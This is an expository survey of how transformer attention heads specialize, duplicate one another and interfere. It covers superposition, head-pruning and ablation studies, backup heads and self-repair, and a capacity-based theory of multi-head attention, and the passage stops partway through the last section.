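# Division of Labor Among Attention Heads: Specialization, Redundancy and Interference

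## How attention heads work and how they can get in each other's way

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a long vector of numbers for each position in the text, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Much of each layer handles every position separately. Attention carries information from one position to another, using several units called attention heads that work in parallel within a layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with eight heads per layer.

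Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head takes one weighted average over the text, which blurs together things that the network may need to keep apart. Eight heads of width 64 take about as much computation as one head of width 512. They also reported that individual heads seemed to learn different tasks. Later researchers found that they could remove many heads from a trained model with little harm, which is odd if each head has its own job. When do the heads of a layer divide the work, when do they duplicate it, and does the need to avoid interference explain the difference?

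### What one head computes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream, since every layer adds to it and none replaces it. Write x_i for the vector at position i. A head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns x_i into a short vector called a query, and W_K turns each x_j into a key of the same width d. The score between the two positions is their scaled dot product:

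s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

The division keeps scores in a moderate range, because the dot product of two random vectors of width d has a variance of about d. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Three positions with scores 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. These weights are the head's attention pattern. In most language models the sum covers only position i and the positions before it.

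The other two matrices determine what the head moves. W_V compresses each x_j to a short value vector, the head averages the values with the weights A_ij, and W_O expands the result back to the size of the residual stream:

head(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_Q and W_K act only through their product, called the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends. W_V and W_O likewise act only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head then writes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that these two products completely determine the head's behavior, so two heads with very different matrices can still behave identically. Because d is much smaller than the width of the residual stream, each circuit can read from or write to only a small set of directions, called the head's subspace.

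### Why heads in one layer cannot read each other

The 2017 paper describes the end of an attention layer as a concatenation. Stack the averaged value vectors r¹, r², … of all H heads into one tall vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. That sounds as if the heads get mixed. Elhage and colleagues showed that they don't. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and multiply out:

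[W_O¹ W_O² … W_O^H] · [r¹; r²; …; r^H] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + … + W_O^H r^H

The layer multiplies each head's result by that head's own block of the output matrix, then adds the products together. Concatenating the heads' results is just an efficient way to compute this sum.

All heads in a layer start from the same residual stream, and none receives another's output, although heads in later layers can read it. A head therefore cannot change its output based on whether another head in its layer is doing the same job. If the heads divide the work, training must have put that division into their weights. Training can do this because the error it corrects depends on the sum of the heads' outputs, so the correction to each head depends on what the others contribute.

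Some designs relax the rule that heads compute attention independently. In talking-heads attention, learned matrices mix the heads' scores before the softmax and their weights after it. However, *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an enhanced version of this design reverted to behaving like ordinary attention at small learning rates.

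### Superposition, with numbers

The residual stream has to carry many facts about a token, such as that it is a name or that it follows a quotation mark. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such properties features and treat each one as a direction. To store a feature at strength *a*, the network adds a unit vector in that direction, multiplied by *a*, and a later part of the network recovers the strength by taking a dot product with the same unit vector. When all directions are at right angles, every readout is exact. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* such directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses these directions can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

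Interference is error in one computation caused by another that uses overlapping directions, weights or attention. For example, a network might store two features, A and B, along directions 72° apart. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0, the readout along A is correctly 1, but the readout along B is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the networks used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five as a pentagon of evenly spaced directions. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and the rest are 144° apart, where the readout error is −0.81.

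Rarity matters because a network can remove these errors when only one feature is active at a time. A cutoff at zero removes the −0.81, and subtracting 0.31 first also removes the neighbor's error, though it weakens a true signal from 1 to 0.69. But if both neighbors of an absent feature are active, its readout is 0.62, and 0.31 of false signal remains after the subtraction. The same tradeoff exists in large models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many neurons in superposition in the early layers of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

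### Three places where interference arises

Interference in an attention layer can start in the scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expand a score into a sum of products, one for each pairing of a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. Some pairings are useful matches, while others contribute only because their vectors happen to overlap. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a construction that shows how large these accidental contributions are. Each token's key is a random signature of d entries, each +1 or −1, and each query is the signature of the token it should find. The right match scores exactly d. A wrong match scores a sum of d random signs, typically about √d in size. At width 64, the scores are 64 and roughly 8, or 8 and 1 after scaling,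 so softmax gives the right match about 1,100 times the weight of a wrong one. This margin is comfortable, but it narrows as a head has to store more relations between tokens whose vectors already overlap.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observed unwanted matches appearing as they trained a single head to pick out, from 16 items, the one that agreed with a selector on two hidden variables. The head's QK circuit kept the components of the two variables separate when it had enough dimensions for both, but components of one interacted with components of the other when it had too few. The heads still reached 99% accuracy in most settings (about 85% with continuous variables and a width of 8). Lee and colleagues suspect that heads can tolerate this compression because softmax favors the highest score. These interactions,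 or cross-terms, therefore don't prove that a head's performance has suffered. A head can also make two kinds of match without confusing them. Given a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that breaks off at a second "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that the attention scores behind this combined a match on "Mary" with a separate match on names of aunts and uncles, without strong cross-terms.

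Functions that share a head can also conflict over its attention pattern, because the head has only one pattern and everything it moves follows it. If two functions need different source positions at the same time and their scores are equal, each gets half the weight and arrives at half strength. Even when both functions use the same source, the head can confuse them. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and what it writes depends only on the word "keep". It therefore promotes both "mind" and "bay" each time, which also raises the probability of the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In this simple case, two specialized heads would remove the error. One would attend to "keep" only from "in" and write "mind", and the other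 would attend to it only from "at" and write "bay".

This reason is not always strong. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviors. It links the two parts of a year ("776" back to "1"), the pieces of a long word ("ability" back to "interpret"), and a line break to an earlier line break. Different tokens trigger each behavior. A position that holds a line break does not also hold the end of a year, so these behaviors should seldom compete for the attention pattern even though they share a head.

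The last place heads can interfere is the residual stream, which they all write to. In the example above, if one head writes along A and another along B, any later component that reads B also picks up 0.31 of A, even if both attention patterns are clean. In the 2017 model, eight heads of width 64 could write to eight perpendicular subspaces, but together they would fill all 512 dimensions and leave none for the token's own identity or for the other layers. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. They also found hints that some heads and neurons erase old information to free up space. How much the heads overlap in real models has to be measured.

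### Three meanings of "division of labor"

When researchers say that attention heads divide the work, they can mean that the heads respond to different inputs, perform different functions, or read from and write to different subspaces. These differences often occur together, but they don't have to.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 that mostly copy, meaning that they attend to an earlier token and make it more likely to come next. Some heads in such models partly specialize in words that the tokenizer splits. After "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". These heads perform the same function as the other copying heads but on different inputs. Heads can also perform different functions on the same inputs. For example, two heads could both be active at every position, with one always attending to the previous token and the other to the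 first token of the text.

The overlap between the subspaces two heads write to is not enough to show whether the heads specialize, duplicate each other or interfere. Two heads could attend to the same tokens and copy the same information, one into dimensions 1–64 and the other into dimensions 65–128. Their subspaces would not overlap at all, yet the second head would add only a backup copy. Two other heads could write to exactly the same dimensions and never interfere, because one writes only in program code and the other only in poetry.

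Two heads can have different weights and still do the same job. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* notes that one can replace any head with two that share its QK circuit and split its output, for example 30% and 70%. The layer computes the same result, and both new heads perform the same function. It therefore helps to call any difference in weights or attention patterns *differentiation*, and to reserve *specialization* for heads that serve distinct functions or pick up distinct features of the data. *Redundancy* is the degree to which one can remove a head, or rebuild it from the others, with little loss.

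### Identical heads stay identical

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter, a property called permutation symmetry. Swapping two heads, along with all four matrices of each, only reorders the terms of the sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows in full. The swap has to move whole heads. In a numerical check in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), exchanging a single coordinate between two heads changed the layer's output. The heads of a 12-head layer have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, all of which give the same output, so "head 7" in one trained model has no special relation to "head 7" in another.

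Because of this symmetry, heads that start with identical weights stay identical throughout training. Let L(a, b) be the loss when one head has weights a and another has weights b, with everything else fixed. Swapping the heads doesn't change the loss, so L(a, b) = L(b, a) for all a and b. Differentiating both sides with respect to a shows that the gradient for the first head at (a, b) equals the gradient for the second head at (b, a). When b = a, both heads therefore receive the same gradient, take the same step, and remain identical. The same argument applies to every later step. Choosing training examples at random doesn't separate the heads, since both get the same examples. A layer that starts with 12 identical heads remains equivalent to a layer with one head whose write is 12 times as large.

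None of this depends on the data or the loss. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) prove more generally that, if training is idealized as infinitely small steps, a network's symmetries create regions of weight space that training can't leave. Their smallest example is the function a₁exp(w₁x) + a₂exp(w₂x). If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂ when training starts, both equalities hold throughout. They prove their detailed results for simpler networks and say that the method extends to transformers.

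Identical heads need something external to make them differ. In practice, random initialization does this by giving every head different starting weights. Noise that affects each head separately can also do it, but not reliably. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) trained convolutional networks, an older design for images, whose features all started out identical, so that only tiny rounding differences in the hardware could separate them. In several runs, the features separated too slowly for the network to recover within 200 passes through the data.

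*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) likewise concludes that, in a simplified attention model, heads can specialize only through asymmetry in the starting weights or in the noisy updates. Noisy updates can create asymmetry there because heads equally aligned with the signal still differ in other directions.

If the starting weights of all 12 heads in a layer come from the same random distribution, and training treats the heads alike, then each head has a one-in-twelve chance of ending up in any role that a single head fills. One might predict which roles will appear in the layer, but not which head will fill each one, from the architecture and data alone. The symmetry also doesn't determine whether a small initial difference between two heads will grow. Training can amplify the difference or shrink it, depending on the task and the course of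 training.

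## Removing heads from trained models

The most direct way to test whether a head has its own function is to remove it from a trained model and see what gets worse. Researchers call this ablation, or pruning when they want a smaller model. In 2019, two groups found that removing a head usually does very little damage, which suggests that the heads in a layer overlap in what they do or that some are spares.

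### The 2019 experiments

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied two trained models. The first translated English into French and had 16 heads in every attention layer. Six of its layers (the encoder) attend within the English sentence, six attend within the French text so far, and six attend from the French to the English. The second was BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

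"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) removed heads from a trained translation model by multiplying their output by zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 96 encoder heads, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed alone, and four of those removals raised it. At the paper's threshold (p < 0.01), chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests.

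Michel and colleagues then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. This did not significantly reduce performance for any of BERT's 12 layers, or for most layers of the translation model. But cutting the translation model's last layer that attends from French to English lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the total. These results slightly understate the losses, because the researchers picked each layer's best head on the same sentences they tested it on. When they picked it on separate sentences, half of the translation model's layers still showed no significant loss.

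To prune the whole model at once, they needed a way to rank heads. They gave each head's output a multiplier ξ, equal to 1 in the intact model, and measured how strongly the loss L responds to a small change in it:

I_h = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

Michel and colleagues could remove up to 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, starting with the lowest-scoring heads. Performance dropped sharply after that. About 92% of the encoder's heads were dispensable when removed individually, yet BLEU fell to around 30 when 80% of them were removed together.

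Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the model adjust while it lost heads. They trained translation models with six encoder layers of eight heads, then attached a gate to each head that could open or shut. Further training minimized

translation loss + λ × Σ_h P(gate h is open)

so that every open gate carried a price, and a larger λ shut more of them. They kept the decoder fixed to prevent the encoder's work from moving there. On a standard English–Russian dataset, they shut 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they shut 44 and lost 0.25.

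The heads that survived longest had recognizable functions:

- A *positional* head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the previous or next token.
- A *syntactic* head finds a grammatical partner clearly more often than a guess based on the usual distance would. The best head for getting from a verb to its object succeeded 78% of the time, against 41% for the guess.
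- A *rare-word* head, always in the first layer, points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

With 17 heads left, the subtitles model still had heads for all of these functions. As Voita and colleagues pruned further, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

A head whose function moves to a surviving head during the extra training was doing something before it was removed. So "38 of 48" measures how few heads can do the work once the model has time to adjust, whereas Michel and colleagues measured what a model uses as it stands. Adler attributes safe pruning to spare capacity for storing relations, which would leave room for the surviving heads to take on more work. In the simplified attention model of Sagitova and colleagues, one can remove all but roughly one head per hidden feature of the data.

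The extra heads may still have been useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained a model from scratch with the same layout as their smallest pruned model for the standard dataset, which had 26 heads instead of 144. It reached 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model and 29.6 for the full one.

### Pruning large language models

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one even at positions where no token is useful to the head. In these cases, many heads in language models put most of their weight on the first token, typically a marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored every head of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by its average weight on this marker. They then removed heads one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many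 subjects. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed the exam result, and most of the removals that worsened it were of low-scoring heads.

Removing many of these heads together had very different effects on different tests, and the multiple-choice results alone would have made most of the heads look redundant. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.649 to 0.643, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that it has to solve in writing, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy at the same ratio, so the damage also depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a ratio of 25% lowered the multiple-choice average from 0.673 to 0.631, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

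Some single heads are indispensable. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four layers of each of four models and tested each version on the 500 math problems in the MATH500 benchmark. Removing head 3 of the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in several models. Other removals improved accuracy; for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct did 16% better on counting and probability without head 0 of layer 15.

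A head could make a model worse at math, because a head that misses the relevant token has to attend to irrelevant ones and writes noise. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of many removals on the same questions they used to measure the gain. Even if 48 versions of a model differed only by luck, the best would usually beat the original. Their follow-up is better evidence. They trained a selector on other questions to choose which head to remove for each new question, and its choices beat removing heads at random. They also beat ordinary sampling from the full model for nearly every number of attempts per question.

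In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL. Like Voita and colleagues, they learned a gate for each head, but they kept the model's weights frozen, so the remaining heads could not learn to take over the functions of those removed. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When they removed 729 heads at random, it rose to 146.82.

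Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also counted the training passages that the model could recite, meaning that it produced the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. Removing heads cut the count from 5,540 to 473 (91.5%). Many of the heads that GPT-2 XL could do without on WikiText-103 had therefore been helping it recite. In the intact model, different heads concentrated their attention on the same position more often on memorized text than on other text, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that the combined effect of these heads produced the recitation. They describe this evidence as correlational.

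The improvement in perplexity is less surprising given that the gates were tuned on other text from the same benchmark, because choosing which heads to keep is a way of fitting a model to a test. Tuning the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed 558 heads and selected a different set.

### What a harmless removal leaves open

How redundant a head is depends on the test and on which other heads remain. Removing a head can be harmless because another head duplicates it, because it does nothing on any input, because it matters only on inputs that the test doesn't include, or because later layers compensate.

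Duplicate heads are easy to miss when researchers remove heads one at a time. Suppose two heads in a layer attend to the same token and each adds 5 to the correct answer's logit, the raw score that a final softmax turns into a probability. Without both heads, the correct answer trails its only serious competitor by 2, but with either one it still leads by 3.

| Heads removed | Lead of the correct answer | Its probability | Loss (−log probability) |
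|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Either one | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Both | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

The model still gets the answer right when either head is removed alone, but gets it wrong when both are removed. Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.048, while removing both raises it by 2.13, about 22 times the sum of the separate increases. The gradient score is also small for each head, at 5 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.0017, so a procedure that ranks heads only once, on the intact model, could remove both.

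The lead in the second column, however, falls by 5 when one head is removed and by 10 when both are, which shows that both contribute. Duplicates look dispensable here because the model's lead is larger than it needs to be, and the excess hardly affects accuracy or loss. A researcher who measures logits has a better chance of noticing duplicate heads.

Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, object to scoring heads in isolation for this reason. Their method groups heads with similar attention behavior, keeps the highest-scoring head in each group and retrains the model briefly. It beat competing methods on two text-classification tasks, especially when few heads were left. But because the grouping uses only attention patterns, it would put two heads that attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them in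 the same group, although neither could replace the other without retraining.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) brought to light the possibility that later layers compensate for removed heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, continues one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three late heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name started to do so. They called these other heads backup name movers.

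*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups mask the effect of removing the name movers. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name was on average 2.57 higher than that of the other name. Removing all three name movers reduced this difference only to 2.29, and the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

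Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed head by head on the intact model can reliably find such backups. A perfectly dormant backup writes nothing useful until the name movers are removed, so it can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as a head that never does anything. Their method removes the name movers first and ranks every other head by how much its removal effect has grown. It ranked a known backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The signal was weaker outside this well-studied case, with an average rank correlation with measured repair of only 0.12 across 12 tests on several mechanisms.

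Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so only later layers can do this repair. The repair is therefore evidence of overlap between layers, but it doesn't show whether heads within a layer duplicate each other.

The effect appears in several models and on general text. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on general text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed.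 If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

Self-repair turned out to be common in later layers but incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it might cover a small part of the loss on one token and more than the whole loss on the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from no backup at all. Before producing its logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, with S and S′ for the factor before and after the removal,

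change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's lost contribution without any other component taking over its function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea of a reserve that switches on. They think that some later components push against an earlier signal all the time, and that removing the signal merely releases the pressure. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and located the one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict. They then moved the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1), through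 neutral (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component r to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2. The component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. An ordinary ablation would show a gain of 2, and a researcher might label the component a backup, although its response to the signal never changed. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

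The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grows as more name movers are removed, which a sloping line would also produce. Their backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were neither fully dormant nor opposed to the answer. A negative slope allows for that if own_r is large enough. Ahmad and colleagues tested the line in detail on only one task and at one answer position, so it's too early to say that all self-repair works this way. If much of it does, an apparent spare copy of a head may be a component with a different usual function, such as keeping the model from becoming overconfident.

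### Experiments that separate the explanations

Removing one head on one test can't distinguish the four explanations, but other interventions can. One is to remove the head together with a suspected partner. Another is to remove the head but freeze the partner, keeping the partner's output the same as in the intact model.

| Why the removal was harmless | Remove the partner too | Freeze the partner | Test on other inputs |
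|---|---|---|---|
| A head in the same layer is a duplicate | Damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects | No extra damage | Little damage while the duplicate remains |
| The head is idle | No extra damage from the pairing | No extra damage | No damage |
| The head serves inputs missing from the test | No extra damage from the pairing | No extra damage | Damage appears |
| A later component compensates | Damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects | Damage appears | Depends on whether it compensates there too |

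Removing both heads does not distinguish a duplicate from a later backup, but freezing the second head's output does. A duplicate in the same layer does not change its output when the first head is removed, so freezing it makes no difference. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups after removing the name movers, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Holding LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed as well separates the effect of rescaling from the rest. The known backups then kept about 80% of the growth in their removal effects, so rescaling does not account for most of that growth.

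It is hardest to establish that a head is idle, because the claim covers every input. A head that attends mainly to the first token throughout one benchmark might do something else in program code or in another language. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links years, pieces of long words and line breaks would look idle on any text without those triggers. Researchers can search a large body of text for places where a head departs from its usual attention pattern, then test the effect of removing it there. A separate check, which requires no removal, is whether a weighted sum of the other heads' outputs can reproduce the head's own output.

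The effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. The pruning studies above set the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They therefore substituted the average over sentences with the same structure but other names, which removes the information about which name appeared and keeps the rest. The same substitution would help explain why removing the first-layer head ruined the math scores. If the average output restored the scores, the models would depend more on the head's constant contribution than on the information it takes from the text.

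Zeroing can also make a useful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only LayerNorm could compensate for its removal. On some tokens, setting the head to zero raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. Some of the improvements in pruning studies could have the same cause. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its output on an unrelated text, would help rule that out.

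Even with the right interventions, one has to know which heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs, and a function that three heads share could survive the loss of any two. The method of Gong and colleagues avoids this search by starting from a chosen set of heads to remove, after which it needs only a couple of runs for each remaining head. Choosing that set usually requires already knowing what some of the heads do.

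## Storing many relations in a small key space

Researchers use removal experiments to infer what the heads of a trained model do, whereas Adler starts from a task of known size and works out how wide a layer's queries and keys must be to solve it. In the resulting theory, using several heads can help even when no token needs to attend to more than one place, because a head responsible for fewer tokens suffers less interference when token vectors overlap.

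### The task and the budget

Suppose a layer has to store in its weights a fixed list of links among m items, such as a link from "France" to "Paris". For each example, it receives a new context, a small subset of the items, and has to find every link within it. "France" must match "Paris" in every context that contains both, and must match nothing when "Paris" is absent. Adler calls this task relational graph recognition.

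Most of the theory concerns permutation graphs, in which every item links to exactly one other and receives exactly one link, as when everyone in a group draws one name for a gift exchange. Each item has only one target, so the blurring that led Vaswani and colleagues to use several heads can't matter here, and any advantage of several heads must have another source.

The residual stream has width d, and each head's queries and keys have width d_k. Each of the m items has a fixed random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. When m is larger than d, these vectors can't all be perpendicular, and the ratio m/d measures how tightly the model has packed them.

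The budget is the total key width of all h heads:

D_K = h × d_k

Adler chose this measure because the amount of computation needed for queries, keys and scores depends almost entirely on the number of heads multiplied by the width of each. Comparing one head of width 64 with eight heads of width 8 therefore isolates the effect of splitting.

The basic model leaves out softmax and values. Each head k gives every ordered pair of items a score S_k(i, j), and the layer reports a link from i to j if

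max over k of S_k(i, j) > τ

with the same threshold τ for all pairs. Under this max-over-heads rule, it is enough for one head to recognize a link, but a false match in any head also counts.

### A lower limit on the budget

A layer that can store any permutation needs a different setting of its weights for each one. There are 512! permutations of 512 items, or about 2^3875, so the weights must store at least 3,875 bits. With d = 64, the query and key matrices contain 2 × 64 × D_K weights. If each weight stores b usable bits, D_K must be at least about 30/b.

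Adler proves the general version for graphs with m′ links:

D_K ≥ c × (m′/d) × log(m²/m′)

Here c is a constant that depends on the precision of the weights, or on how far the scores must clear the threshold when the weights are bounded in size. For a permutation graph, m′ = m and the bound is proportional to (m/d) log m. The bound doesn't depend on the number of heads, so any advantage of many narrow heads over a single wide one has to come from how close each design can get to it.

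### Giving each head its own block of items

If all item vectors were perpendicular, one head would be enough, because Adler's random signatures of +1s and −1s can distinguish m items when the signatures' length is proportional to log m.

The difficulty with overlapping vectors is that a head can't read off exactly which item it has received. Adler's construction limits the damage by dividing the items among the heads:

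1. Split the m source items into separate blocks of B items and give each head one block. Adler uses B = d, which takes m/d heads.
2. Draw a random signature of d_k signs for every item.
3. Write a lookup table for each head. A source item in the head's block gets its partner's signature as its query, the partner gets its own signature as its key, and all other entries are zero.
4. Turn the table into weights that act on item vectors. The head takes the dot product of the incoming vector with every item's vector, then uses the results to weight the rows of the table and add them up. If the vectors were perpendicular, this would return exactly the right row.
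5. Report a link wherever some head's score exceeds d_k/2.

With m = 512 and d = 64, the first head handles links from items 1–64, the second handles links from items 65–128, and so on through eight heads. Each head performs the same function, finding an item's partner, but for a different set of 64 items.

### Why a larger block makes more noise

The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions can be positive or negative and has a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.125 when d = 64. Step 4 therefore returns the right row plus a small multiple of every other row in the block. These B small contributions have random signs, so in each entry of the query they add up to a typical size of √(B/d). With the intended ±1 included, each entry of the query and of the key has a typical size of √(1 + B/d).

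For a pair of items that aren't linked, the products of these entries also have random signs. Each product has a typical size of 1 + B/d, and the score adds d_k of them:

noise ≈ (1 + B/d) × √d_k

For a linked pair, the two signatures agree in every entry and contribute d_k. Suppose the key dimensions across all heads total 64. A single head handling all 512 items has a signal of 64 and typical noise of 9 × 8 = 72, so it can't reliably distinguish linked pairs from chance matches. With eight heads handling 64 items each, the signal in each head is only 8, but the typical noise is lower still, at 2 × √8 ≈ 5.7.

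The layer has to keep about m² pairs on the correct side of the threshold, so the largest noise matters more than the typical noise. The largest of that many random values exceeds the typical one by a factor proportional to √log m. The signal stays ahead if

d_k ≥ C × (1 + B/d)² × log m

for some constant C. One head has B = m, so when m is much larger than d it needs about (m/d)² log m key dimensions. With m/d heads, B = d and each head needs a width proportional to log m. The total is then about (m/d) log m, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

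These formulas describe growth for large m/d. In a layer of ordinary size the saving is smaller than the factor of m/d that they suggest. Replacing B with m/h in the condition above makes the total budget proportional to h × (1 + m/(dh))². For m/d = 8, this gives:

| Number of heads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative total budget | 81 | 50 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 50 |

Eight heads need about 40% of the budget that one head needs, and four heads do almost as well. Beyond eight, making the blocks smaller removes little noise, because random signatures match by accident even when nothing leaks in from other items. Each head also gets a smaller share of the budget, which weakens its signal.

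### What the other heads do in the meantime

A head still produces a query when it receives an item from another head's block. Its table has no row for that item, but the item's vector overlaps with all the vectors that do have rows. When B = d, the resulting query is about as long as one for an item in the head's own block, but it matches no signature in particular. The max-over-heads rule discards these weak matches if each stays below the threshold.

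Adding the heads' scores would not discard them. In fact, the sum of the scores of all h heads is

Σ_k S_k(i, j) = x_iᵀ (Σ_k W_Q,kᵀ W_K,k) x_j

and the expression in parentheses is a single matrix, which one head of width D_K could have produced. Splitting a budget therefore gains nothing if the layer simply adds the scores. There has to be a nonlinear step between scoring and combining, such as the maximum in Adler's basic model or the softmax inside each head of a transformer.

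Adler also analyzes a version with softmax, in which each head turns its scores into attention weights over the context. The layer adds the heads' weights and reports a link where the total exceeds ½. The block construction still works with a budget proportional to (m/d)(log m)², but it is unclear whether the extra factor of log m is necessary.

The proof also requires the context to be long compared with the number of heads. A head that has no match for an item spreads its weight more or less at random, giving each of ℓ context items 1/ℓ on average. With eight heads and 16 items, the seven heads not assigned to the source item add 7/16 ≈ 0.44 to every candidate, which is close to the threshold. With 64 items, they add 0.11.

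### How much budget trained layers needed

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Adler trained the basic model, with no softmax or values, on permutation graphs of 64 to 512 items in 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. The item vectors were random and stayed fixed, so the layer could learn only its query and key weights and the threshold. Each context held 16 items, sampled so that about half had their partner present.

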